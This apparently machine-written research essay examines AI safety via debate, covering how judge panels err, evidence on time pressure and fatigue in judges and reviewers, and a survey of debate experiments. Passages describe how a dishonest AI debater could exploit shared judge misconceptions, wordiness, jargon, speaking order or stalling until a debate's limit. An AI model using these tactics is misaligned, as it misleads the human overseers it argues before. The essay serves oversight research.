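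All these figures assume that a slip at one step doesn't make a slip at another more or less likely. This is reasonable for misread digits but not for misunderstandings. Suppose that nine judges in ten never slip, while the tenth has misunderstood a definition and gets 10% of the steps wrong. The average slip rate is still 1%, but a randomly chosen judge now has a 90% chance of getting through 100 steps without a slip, instead of 37%, although the tenth judge almost never does.

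### Three judges and one mistake

Checking every step twice works well against slips if the slips are independent. If each check goes wrong on 1% of steps, both would go wrong on only one step in 10,000. If the judge looked again whenever the checks disagreed, and settled each disagreement correctly, the chance of getting all 100 steps right would rise from 37% to 99%. But if half of the slips recurred on the second check, both checks would go wrong on 0.5% of steps, and the chance would rise to only 61%.

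A randomised verifier doesn't have this problem, because it tosses new coins for every run. If it is wrong a third of the time, whatever the debaters do, the majority of three runs is wrong 26% of the time, and the majority of 101 runs is wrong less than once in a thousand times.

Irving and colleagues suggest that a majority vote of several randomly chosen people may be better than a single judge. If each of three judges is wrong in 10% of debates and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 2.8%. But suppose that 5% of debates contain arguments that mislead everybody, accounting for half of each judge's errors. If the remaining errors are independent, the majority of three is wrong in 5.8% of debates, and adding more judges can't bring the figure below 5%.

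For example, a debater might argue that patients will notice the benefit of a drug because a trial found a "statistically significant" improvement. This means an improvement as large as the one observed would be unlikely if the drug had no effect, but the improvement may still be tiny. If all three judges take "significant" to mean "large", they will agree on the wrong verdict, and their agreement will make it look more reliable than it is.

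Human judges' errors aren't purely random, because debaters can talk people into mistakes. A debater who wants to win has a reason to look for errors that many judges share. Irving and colleagues expect strong debaters to try to influence belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. Their attempts could help the honest side if the bias is easier to reduce than to increase. Irving and colleagues also suggest giving more weight to people who test well as judges and identifying questions that people can't judge reliably.

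Judges with different training are less likely to share a mistake, but a simple vote can waste that advantage. If one of the three judges in the drug debate is a statistician, the other two can outvote the only one who understood the claim. A split vote is therefore more useful as a reason to recheck the disputed step than as a verdict.

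## What studies of working judges and reviewers show about time and tiredness

The slip rates above are illustrative. Real ones have to come from studies of people whose jobs involve judging, such as court judges, patent examiners, nurses, and reviewers of papers or code.

Judges and reviewers might miss an error because they have too little time for the case, because they get worse as a session goes on, or because they have so many cases that some get hardly any attention. The first problem requires more minutes per step, the second shorter sessions, and the third more people to share the cases.

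Few studies can count missed errors, because in most jobs nobody knows which decisions were wrong. Researchers usually see only a change in how often people say yes.

### Planted errors

Medical journals have avoided this problem by deliberately adding errors to papers. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that the British Medical Journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers. On average, the 221 who replied commented on two of the eight.

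Schroter and colleagues (2008) ran a larger test at the same journal in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* They sent 607 reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors. The reviewers reported an average of 2.6 errors (29%) in the first paper and 3.0 in the third. Training some of the reviewers between papers made little difference.

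These reviewers did not have to finish within an hour, so people who know a field can miss most of the serious errors in a paper even when they work at their own pace. The figures probably overstate how many errors they missed, because a reviewer who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list the other eight.

A debate judge has an easier task than a peer reviewer, because Bob has already named the step to check. Rates from peer review are therefore a better guide to how well a person would do without a debate than with one.

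### Hours per patent application

The United States Patent and Trademark Office has unintentionally run something close to an experiment on time limits. Its examiners search for earlier inventions and decide whether an application deserves a patent. With each promotion, the office expects them to work faster and cuts their hours per application by 10 to 15%. Examiners at the top of the scale get about half as long per application as those at the bottom.

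Frakes and Wasserman used these cuts in review time in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2014). Their data covered 1.4 million applications, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). Examiners at pay grade 14 had a grant rate 29% higher than those at grade 7.

Frakes and Wasserman followed the same examiners through a series of promotions, because differences between grades could arise from the office promoting lenient examiners more often. After a promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that doubling the time for every application would lower the office's overall grant rate by 19 percentage points.

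The main rival explanation is experience. A comment on the patent law blog Written Description (2014), by the scholar who discussed the paper at a conference, cites earlier work by Lemley and Sampat. They found that more experienced examiners grant more patents, apparently not only because of who stays in the job. Experience builds up gradually, whereas the hours drop on promotion, so following individual examiners helps to separate the two effects. But promotion can also change other things, such as how closely a supervisor checks the work. The extra grants count as mistakes only if examiners with enough time usually decide correctly, which Frakes and Wasserman assume.

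Frakes and Wasserman explain the result by a legal rule. The patent office presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner who has found no ground for refusal when the time runs out is expected to grant it. They report elsewhere that the average examination takes 19 hours, which is generous by the standards of a debate judge but can still be too short for a thorough search. A shortage of time here leads examiners to grant more bad applications, rather than to make random errors in both directions.

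### More cases for the same judges

A party that loses in an American federal court can ask a regional court of appeals, called a circuit, to overturn the decision. In 2002 the government told its immigration board to clear a backlog of about 56,000 deportation cases. Appeals against the board's hurried decisions went straight to the circuits, mostly to the Second, which includes New York, and the Ninth, which includes California. The caseloads of these two courts rose by more than 40%, but Congress added no judges.

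*Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang, 2011) looks at civil appeals in the same courts, such as disputes over contracts or copyright. These appeals were unrelated to the surge in immigration cases, so any change in their outcomes probably came from the extra work. Before the surge, an average of about 10% of civil appeals in the Second Circuit and 13% in the Ninth overturned at least part of a decision. Three years into the surge, that share had fallen by about four percentage points in both circuits, a relative drop of between a third and two fifths. The share in the other circuits stayed roughly flat.

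The Second Circuit had already been through a similar shortage between 1996 and 1998, when vacancies rose to five of its 13 seats. The court overturned fewer decisions during that time, and reversals rebounded once the Senate had filled four of the seats. The judges' politics can't explain both the fall and the rise, because the departures and the new appointments each increased the share of Democratic appointees.

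The design is strong, but only two courts received the surge of cases, and the records don't show which of the reversals that didn't happen were legally required. Huang points out that an overloaded court may even be right to defer to a trial judge who had more time for the case, since a hurried reversal can introduce an error. The data also don't show how the heavier caseload changed the judges' work. They may have read less, relied more on their staff or held shorter hearings.

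In software, AI tools have caused an even larger overload. Programmers usually submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer asked in June 2025 for twice as many completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests from a panel of 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

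Output per developer had nearly doubled by the tenth month. Pull requests roughly tripled from their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of all pull requests | Before the surge | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
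| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI program | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before. If a comment is a sign of careful reading, reviewers read a few pull requests as carefully as before and approved the rest with little scrutiny, rather than reading all of them less carefully.

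Despite this, the share of pull requests that reverted a change, meaning they undid it after it had taken effect, fell slightly. The fall doesn't show that reviewers missed fewer errors, because a missed error leads to a revert only if someone notices the fault, traces it to that change, and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it.

Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold at the usage levels of April 2026, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. He and his colleagues can't tell whether these fixes corrected old faults or new ones in AI-written code. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code base, which makes a wave of immediate repairs less likely. But neither count would include a fault in a calculation that runs once a year.

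The AI reviewers may also have caught faults that people missed, in which case we could infer nothing about the human reviewers from a flat revert rate. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop but acknowledge that their measures miss defects. Their data come from one company, where developers chose when to start using AI.

Human reviewers have also been writing fewer comments on code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024. On changes with no trace of AI, they wrote 46% as many, although they still reviewed about 80% of those changes.

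This looks like what happened to the civil appeals, where a surge in one kind of case reduced the scrutiny of another, but the comparison is looser because there were no unaffected organisations to serve as a control. Reviewers may also write fewer comments if the code is cleaner or an AI program has already pointed out the obvious faults.

### The parole judges and their breaks

The best-known evidence that judgement declines over a session comes from parole hearings in Israel. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges over 50 days. A case took about six minutes, and the judges stopped twice a day to eat. They granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end. After the break, the rate returned to 65%.

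Danziger and colleagues suggest that tired judges choose the easier option of refusing a prisoner's request. Refusals took 5.2 minutes on average, against 7.4 for favourable rulings, and their written verdicts were about half as long.

Danziger and colleagues' explanation works only if the order of the cases is unrelated to their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, collected another 227 decisions and interviewed lawyers, a judge and other hearing participants. They found that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session, and such prisoners are less likely to get parole at any time of day. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they accounted for whether prisoners had a lawyer.

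Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that much of the drop in favourable rulings before a break could occur without any tiredness. He simulated a judge who decides every case correctly but won't start one that looks too long to finish in time. Favourable rulings take longer, so fewer of them fit before the break. With five minutes left, 12% of the favourable cases would still fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones.

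Suppose 36 of every 100 prisoners deserve parole, which is close to the real grant rate. About four of the favourable cases and 29 of the unfavourable ones are short enough to fit into those last five minutes, so the judge grants only 13% of the cases heard then. The judge hears the longer cases at the start of the next session, which raises its grant rate.

The simulated judge has to guess in advance how long a case will take. When Glöckner removed this guess from the simulation, a smaller drop of roughly 15% remained. It arose because Danziger and colleagues had left out the last 5% of cases in each session, and because similar rulings tended slightly to follow each other.

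In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) studied 804 newly collected rulings from the same parole system. They included the cases at the end of each session, analysed prisoners with and without lawyers separately, and found little sign that judges were aiming for a fixed session length. The grant rate still fell, but only from about 60% to around 30%. Two of the four authors had worked on the original study, so this is not an independent replication.

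Meier and colleagues also estimate that early release made prisoners less likely to return to prison. If so, the judges who refused more requests late in a session weren't preventing later crime by being stricter, which suggests the late refusals may have been mistakes. But this estimate, too, relies on the order of cases being close to random.

### Larger studies of tiredness

Medical studies have far larger samples. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined about two million visits to 317 doctors in Israeli army clinics between 2015 and 2019. The table gives the share of visits that ended in each decision. The last two columns cover only patients with nose and throat infections and patients with low back pain.

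| Hour of the visit | Sick leave | Referral to emergency care | Antibiotics | Spinal X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 12.4% | 2.3% | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| 12:00 | 10.9% | 3.0% | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| 13:00 | 10.6% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| 16:00 | 8.0% | 3.0% | 8.8% | 1.4% |

Gutman and colleagues attribute the fall in sick leave and the rise in emergency referrals to fatigue. But the doctors saw different patients at eight than at four, which could also explain these trends. A soldier who wakes up with a fever, for example, will probably go to the clinic in the morning. Decisions about antibiotics and X-rays showed no consistent trend, although the researchers had chosen them because earlier work had linked such decisions to fatigue.

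Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, used a better comparison. Nurses on Sweden's telephone advice line rate how urgently each caller needs care. The morning and afternoon shifts overlap for part of the day, so nurses who have worked for hours take calls alongside nurses who have just arrived, and callers are assigned to them essentially by chance. The researchers also compared calls before and after breaks in busy periods.

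Researchers first explored a pilot set of 203,100 judgements by 200 nurses, and a journal accepted their plan before the main analysis. They predicted that tired nurses would give their own most common rating more often and would rate calls as more urgent. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if tiredness had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

Andersson and colleagues criticise most earlier research for not specifying in advance which choice tired people should favour. If doctors prescribe more in the afternoon, a researcher can call prescribing the easy option, and if they operate less, the researcher can say the same of waiting. The Andersson study is also limited because it measures which ratings nurses tend to give, not how often they are wrong. It would not detect a tired nurse who gave the usual mix of ratings but gave them to the wrong callers.

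Financial forecasts do have right answers. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, in which analysts were less accurate and relied more on rules of thumb when they issued many forecasts in a day. But those analysts also had less time for each forecast, so the result may be due to hurry instead of tiredness.

Danziger and colleagues explained their results by drawing on a version of the theory in which acts of self-control use up a limited mental resource. That version has done badly in laboratory tests. Glöckner cites a joint test by 23 laboratories with 2,142 participants, which found a difference of 0.04 standard deviations between people who had just done a demanding task and people who hadn't. The drop in the original parole data corresponds to 1.96 standard deviations. A laboratory task may be less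 tiring than a day in court, but the gap between the two effects is very large.

Attention declines during monotonous tasks. In a 1948 experiment, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its rare double jumps. They missed about one in six of these double jumps during the first half-hour and about one in four after that. A judge who checked a thousand sums and expected nearly all of them to be right would be in a similar position. Showing the judge only the steps an opponent had disputed would give them more reason to stay alert.

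The task in *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) is closer to debate, because people compared two texts. The 251 volunteers made 1,999 comparisons in total, each time picking which of two short opinion pieces a human had written. Both writers had access to a chatbot, but Tabach had warned one of them that software would check for AI. The volunteers picked the warned writer's piece as the human one 54.1% of the time.

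That share was 54.1% in the first third of their sessions and 54.0% in the last, and Tabach concludes that there was no clear fatigue effect. But the volunteers judged only about eight pairs each, and anyone who got tired could leave. The results are also too weak for a firm conclusion, because with about 670 choices in each third, chance alone could produce a five-percentage-point difference between the first and the last, which is more than the volunteers' whole lead over guessing.

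Speed appeared to matter more. In the fastest quarter of choices, which took less than 10.6 seconds, people picked the warned writer 48% of the time, close to chance, compared with 55 to 57% in the slower quarters. But people who answered that quickly may not have been trying, so more time might not have helped them.

### From courts and clinics to arguments

The evidence that lack of time affects decisions is stronger than the evidence that tiredness does. The research on patents measures hours directly, and the research on appeals has the most convincing design. The effects of too little time per case are hard to separate from those of too many cases, because a court with 40% more cases and the same working hours has 29% less time for each. As for tiredness, the decline over a session is less than half as large in the newer parole data as in the older data, and the study with the best safeguards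 found no effect.

Results on parole and triage apply only partly to judging debates. There is often no agreed right answer about whether to release a prisoner or how urgent a phone call is, so these studies detect shifts toward one decision or another. A step in an argument usually either follows or doesn't, and a judge could become less accurate about this without favoring either answer.

If time pressure and tiredness do bias judges, they probably bias them toward the verdict that takes less work. Hurried examiners tended to grant patents, overloaded courts tended to let decisions stand, and busy reviewers tended to approve code without comment. Parole judges, for whom refusal was quicker, tended to refuse. If a debate judge has to write reasons for rejecting one of Alice's steps but not for accepting it, pressure would tend to help a dishonest Alice. If accepting a step took more work,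 pressure would tend to hurt an honest Alice.

Appeals resemble debates most closely, because one side names an error in an earlier decision, the other side defends the decision, and judges who did not hear the original case choose between them. The courts flooded with cases overturned fewer decisions even though a lawyer pointed to the alleged error. A judge with too many debates to decide may therefore let a faulty step stand even when the opponent has found it. But an AI debater might narrow the dispute further than a lawyer does, to a single inference instead of a whole ruling, and the judge would then need less time.

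None of these studies had people check reasoning with known errors for a whole day. Pandit and colleagues' annotators did similar work, labelling the steps of mathematical solutions, but the published average doesn't show whether they missed more errors in the afternoon. Researchers could test this directly by planting errors in a set of steps and shuffling the steps, so that each one came early for some judges and late for others. Varying the minutes allowed per step and the number of steps per day would then separate the effects of hurry, overload and tiredness.

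## What happened when people judged debates with little time

Several research groups have had people judge debates on questions with known answers and counted how often the judges chose the right side. Most of these debates took less than five minutes to read. The experiments up to 2024 are outdated, because their debaters were people or language models much weaker than today's.

### An hour of free argument

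In their early debates in 2019, Barnes and colleagues let the debaters argue in free text, with up to 350 characters per statement. They planned to show the transcripts to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. To test whether the debates helped, they would compare the judges' answers after a debate with two baselines, their answers before reading anything and their answers after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer.

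The researchers gave up this plan, partly because the workers tried to finish as fast as possible. They then used more capable judges, who could question the debaters. Even very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour did not reliably find the right answer. They had trouble keeping track of which objections were still unanswered. The dishonest debater could also ignore a question, pretend not to understand it or ask another in return, and more time for such exchanges doesn't help a judge find the flaw.

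So the team changed the format instead of adding time. They introduced the 250-character arguments and the ten-minute limit, and gave each debater another 250 characters for objections. The debate then moved to one of the disputed objections, and the judge decided mainly on the last round. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time. They set the target that high because they wanted honesty to have a clear advantage, and because such a target is quicker to check than a small statistical difference between groups. They tested new rules mostly among themselves. The hour and the ten minutes belong to different kinds of debate, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of a shorter limit.

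### Ninety seconds, then five minutes

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested a much tighter time limit. Their questions came from QuALITY, a collection of hard questions about long texts, most of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words, which take about 21 minutes to read at 238 words a minute. Hired writers argued for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one in up to 500 characters, and backed each argument with one to three quotes. The two arguments didn't respond to each other.

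The 194 judges, again from Mechanical Turk, had 90 seconds with the story and 30 more to choose an answer. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotes, and some saw the story, quotes and arguments. Quotes improved accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further. On the largest group of questions, about half of the total, judges were right 68% of the time with the story alone, 73% with quotes added, and 72% with both quotes and arguments added. The order was the same on the other questions.

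In a pilot with fewer judges, Parrish and colleagues had already looked into whether lack of time was the problem. They first gave judges 60 seconds, but several complained that they couldn't read the arguments in that time, so the next round allowed 90 seconds on half of the questions. The last round compared 90 seconds with 120. Accuracy hardly changed, and if anything was slightly lower at 120 seconds. In the main experiment, the median judge who saw arguments answered after 57 seconds, about half a minute before the limit. Judges who took longer on average were no more accurate.

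The time limit therefore did not hold most judges back, though more careful reading might still have helped them. The judges earned 15 cents per question and another 40 cents if they were right. Someone who was right 65% of the time and spent 90 seconds on each question made $16.40 an hour, or nearly 14 cents per half-minute. Spending another half-minute on the same question would have paid only if it raised the chance of a right answer by 34 percentage points, so the judges had good reason not to use the extra time that a longer limit gave them.

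In a survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or stopped using them after finding them misleading.

A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), gave judges more to read and more time. Writers produced counter-arguments to the existing arguments, and 16 freelancers, the better half of a pilot group of 32, replaced the crowdworkers. In the pilot, these 16 had no time limit while they read the arguments. Their median times were 73 seconds for the first arguments and quotes, 56 seconds for the counter-arguments, and 117 seconds once they could look at the story. A limit of five minutes per judgement was generous compared with these times.

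| What the judges saw besides the story | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Quotes, arguments and counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Quotes, with more reward for abstaining | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Quotes, arguments and counter-arguments, with more reward for abstaining | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant. The judges, the pay and the format had all changed along with the time limit, so comparing the 90-second and five-minute results doesn't isolate the effect of time. Still, these judges read carefully and had time to spare, and the arguments did not help them either. They could already search the story and read the best quotes from both sides, so the arguments had little to add.

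### Judges who could not see the story

Debate began to help when only the debaters could read the story. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used this setup with hard questions from the same collection. Nineteen people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotes that the software marked as genuine.

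For comparison, some judges questioned a single advocate, who argued for the wrong answer half the time and had twice as much space as each debater, in what Michael and colleagues call a consultancy. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 25 if the methods were equally good. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advocates, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so having an opponent made no measurable difference.

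The judges decided when to stop. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who had put 80% on the right answer would score better after another round only if it raised that figure above about 83%. Debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average and consultancies 4.0. Over all the experiments, a session was about 1,000 words long, which takes a little over four minutes to read. The quotes in a debate revealed about 3.5% of the story.

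Consultancies were longer than debates, and judges were less accurate in them, but the length may not have caused the mistakes. Judges who are unsure ask for another round, so hard cases tend to run longer. The judges found consultancies considerably harder than debates because they couldn't tell whether the advocate was lying or hiding something.

There is also some evidence that judges stopped too soon. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, they ended the debate after one round, before either side could answer the other. In another 8%, they stopped right after changing their minds. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait for one more round in both situations. Estimating how much that would help requires the same figures for correct verdicts, because if a quarter of those also came after one round, there would be no evidence that stopping then led to mistakes.

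Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, limited the length instead. Two copies of the language model GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds with at most 150 words per argument. A single advocate had 300 words per argument, so both kinds of transcript held at most 900 words. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people as judges and kept the 21 who agreed best with the others and explained their verdicts well. These judges were right 88% of the time with a debate, 78% with a single advocate and 60% with only the question and the two answers.

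Debates and consultancies had the same word limit, so the ten-point gap between them can't come from the amount of text. The 28-point gap between debates and judges with no help is harder to interpret, because those judges also saw no quotes, and in the 2022 experiments quotes alone accounted for all of the improvement. But consultants could quote too, and in the 2023 experiment they revealed more of the story than the debaters did. The advantage of debate over consultancy therefore probably comes from having an opponent who can point out what the other side left out or misrepresented.

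### Six hundred words about mirror life

Two studies from October 2026 used recent models and many more judges, each of whom saw only one debate. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of statements about ten scientific developments that few people know well, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded research into them but gave up because they weren't viable.

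The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each wrote three turns of at most 100 words, a limit meant to hold the judges' attention. A full debate of 600 words takes about two and a half minutes to read. The judges chose a statement before and after reading, and rated their confidence each time.

| Condition | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
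| Single advocate | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a question about a related subject | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |

The gain from debate was statistically significant, but well under half of the judges had been right at first, so guessing again would have raised their accuracy to about 50%. Individual changes of mind are better evidence that the debates helped. Of the 54 judges who were wrong at first, 19 switched to the right statement (35%), while 4 of the 38 who were right switched to the wrong one (11%). In consultancy, where judges heard a single advocate, the two rates were almost equal, at 41% and 44%. Guessing would not produce such a difference between debate and consultancy.

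The size of the gain is less certain. In two further experiments, more than 200 other judges read a debate and then discussed it in a group. Before the discussion, their accuracy had already risen by 11 points in one experiment and 4 in the other. The average gain across these judges and the first group was about ten points, from roughly 48% to 59%. The final scores of the debate and single-advocate groups are also only nine points apart, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. Carro and colleagues report that their judges gained more than those in a 2025 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, who were more accurate to begin with.

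The group discussions tested whether extra time helps after the reading is over. Two to four people talked for 3 to 10 minutes while a coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. In the other version, one person exchanged three rounds of messages with two language models that argued for opposite statements. Carro and colleagues limited each reply to 50 words, again to hold people's attention. Accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which is within the range of chance.

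Combining verdicts without discussion looked more promising. Carro and colleagues later formed 72 groups of three judges who had judged the same debate and counted each group's majority answer, which was right 43% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the post-debate figure to 65%. They didn't test other limits than 50 and 100 words, so their results don't show whether judges would have stopped paying attention to longer messages or learned more from them.

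### Four detective stories

The other study of October 2026 set a minimum reading time instead of a maximum. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models debate who was guilty in four short detective stories. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each debate had six turns, two each for the facts, the arguments and the rebuttals. The judges saw only the debate, and a countdown kept them from skipping ahead.

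The countdown lasted 61 to 83 seconds per debate, based on a reading speed of 600 words a minute. That implies debates of about 610 to 830 words, which would take two and a half to three and a half minutes to read at 238 words a minute. Liu and colleagues then excluded 29 people who had read faster than 400 words a minute and two who didn't know what the story was about, leaving 369 judges.

Liu and colleagues mainly asked whether style could sway a verdict. In most of the debates, they rewrote one side's arguments to rely on its opening facts, use more words, use more jargon, or include a logical fallacy. On average, this raised the share of verdicts for the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. They kept a rewrite only if it swayed at least one of six language models and pushed none the other way, so the figure applies to rewrites chosen for their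 effect. Each of the four styles had an estimated effect of 7 to 11 points, but the groups were too small to confirm any of these effects separately.

About 52% of all verdicts were correct, barely better than chance. There was no comparison group of judges who saw no debate, so we can't tell whether the debates helped, hurt or made no difference. Accuracy also varied widely between stories. Among the 242 judges whose written reasons Liu and colleagues analysed, accuracy was as follows.

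| Story | Who spoke first | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Our Quarterback Is Missing | Accuser of the culprit | 72% |
| The Diamond Necklace | Accuser of the culprit | 66% |
| The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy | Accuser of the innocent suspect | 51% |
| The Missing Briefcase | Accuser of the innocent suspect | 29% |

Liu and colleagues attribute part of this pattern to speaking order. Over all 369 judges, accuracy was 63% when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the order never changed within a story, so the two stories in the lower half of the table may just be harder. The six language models' results are weak evidence against this, since on the unaltered debates they gave 8 right answers out of 12 for those two stories and 5 out of 12 for the first two. However, what is hard for a model may be easy for a person, and only a test of each story in both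 orders could show whether speaking order affected accuracy.

*The Diamond Necklace* shows that a judge can read a whole debate and still miss the most important evidence. A necklace disappears from a bedroom, and a guest's pointed heels have left marks in the carpet. Of the 34 judges who explained their verdict by physical evidence, 29 were right, compared with only 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons. Many of those 16 suspected another guest, a colonel who could easily have hidden a necklace in his large coat pockets. The debates were short enough to read twice in seven minutes, so these judges probably needed help weighing the clues more than they needed time.

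The judges' confidence did not indicate how well they had weighed the arguments. Those who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time.

### What length and time explain

The results differ widely even though the debates were similar in length.

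| Experiment | Judges | Limit | Right with debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one argument per side | 194 | 90 seconds | 72% | 73% with quotes |
| Parrish and colleagues, with counter-arguments | 16 | 5 minutes per judgement | 72% | 75% with quotes |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 19 | Judge stops, with a penalty per round | 84% | 74% with a single advocate |
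| Khan and colleagues | 21 | 900 words | 88% | 78% with a single advocate, 60% with no help |
| Carro and colleagues | 92 | 600 words | 58% | 49% with a single advocate |
| Liu and colleagues | 369 | At least 61 to 83 seconds | 52% | None |

In the last four experiments, a typical debate took between two and a half and a little over four minutes to read, but accuracy ranged from 52% to 88%. Length can't explain a 36-point spread. The two experiments with high accuracy used selected or practised judges, and their debaters could show quotes that the judges knew were genuine. The judges in the two recent experiments were newcomers and had to take the debaters' facts on trust. The questions also differed, so no single cause stands out.

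Practice seems to help a little. Judges who answered at least 50 questions in the 90-second experiment improved by about four percentage points, mostly after the first 20. They showed no sign of tiring, but they could choose when to work and when to stop.

Of these experiments, only the pilot with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds changed the time limit and kept nearly everything else the same, and its limits spanned only one minute. The others don't show whether a judge who gets 58% right in three minutes would do better in thirty, and none of them used a 10,000-word debate.

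Extra words may also sway judges without informing them. In the 90-second experiment, each ten extra words made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer an argument supported, even though arguments for right and wrong answers were equally long. The wordier rewrites of the detective debates had the largest estimated effect of the four styles, 11 points, but this could have been chance. If judges take length as a sign of strength, a generous word limit will help a debater who fills it when the other doesn't.

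A proper test would vary the length of the debate and the judge's time separately. Researchers could choose 100 questions and have the same two debaters argue each one in 300, 900 and 2,700 words. The debaters would need to know the limit in advance, because a long debate cut off after 300 words may lack the replies that matter. Judges would then get one, four or twelve minutes, chosen at random. They could not submit early, and most of their pay would depend on being right, so they would gain nothing by hurrying. Every question would appear at every length and time limit, so that no time limit would look better just because its judges got easier stories. Each side would speak first equally often.

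Some judges would see only the quotes, or a single advocate with the same number of words. Without these comparison groups, a rise in accuracy might mean only that people answer better when they know more, whether or not the advocate has an opponent.

Such an experiment needs about 350 verdicts for each time limit, or 1,050 for all three, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70%, and the comparison groups would add to that total. With 92 judges per group, as in the debate condition of Carro and colleagues, it could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more.

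The results could then distinguish three explanations that the existing studies do not separate. If judges did better with more minutes on the same text, they had been short of time. If they did better with longer debates when they had time to read them, they had been short of information. If they gave worse verdicts after four minutes with 2,700 words than after four minutes with 900, the extra text itself would be the cause.

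## What to conclude from a debate that stops early

In most of the experiments with human judges, the judge had to pick a side when the debate ended, even if the debaters were still arguing about the point that mattered. In the example with the primes below 16, if the rules allow only two halvings, the debate stops with Alice claiming that there are two primes from 8 to 11 and Bob denying it, and the judge can't tell from the transcript who is right.

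The judge can then give one of three verdicts. The judge can decide for one side on the merits if they can settle what is left, here by testing four numbers. The judge can rule by default for the side without the burden of proof, so if Alice had to establish her count, Bob wins because she hasn't done so. Or the judge can declare the question "not decidable within this limit" and accept neither answer.

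Awarding every unresolved dispute to the same side is simple, but it rewards delay. If unresolved disputes go to Bob, he can reject a true count without identifying an error. If they go to Alice, she can state a false count and wait for the debate to reach its limit. The debate about primes below 2^1000 needs about 1,000 halvings, so with a limit of six, the favoured side would almost always win, whatever the true count.

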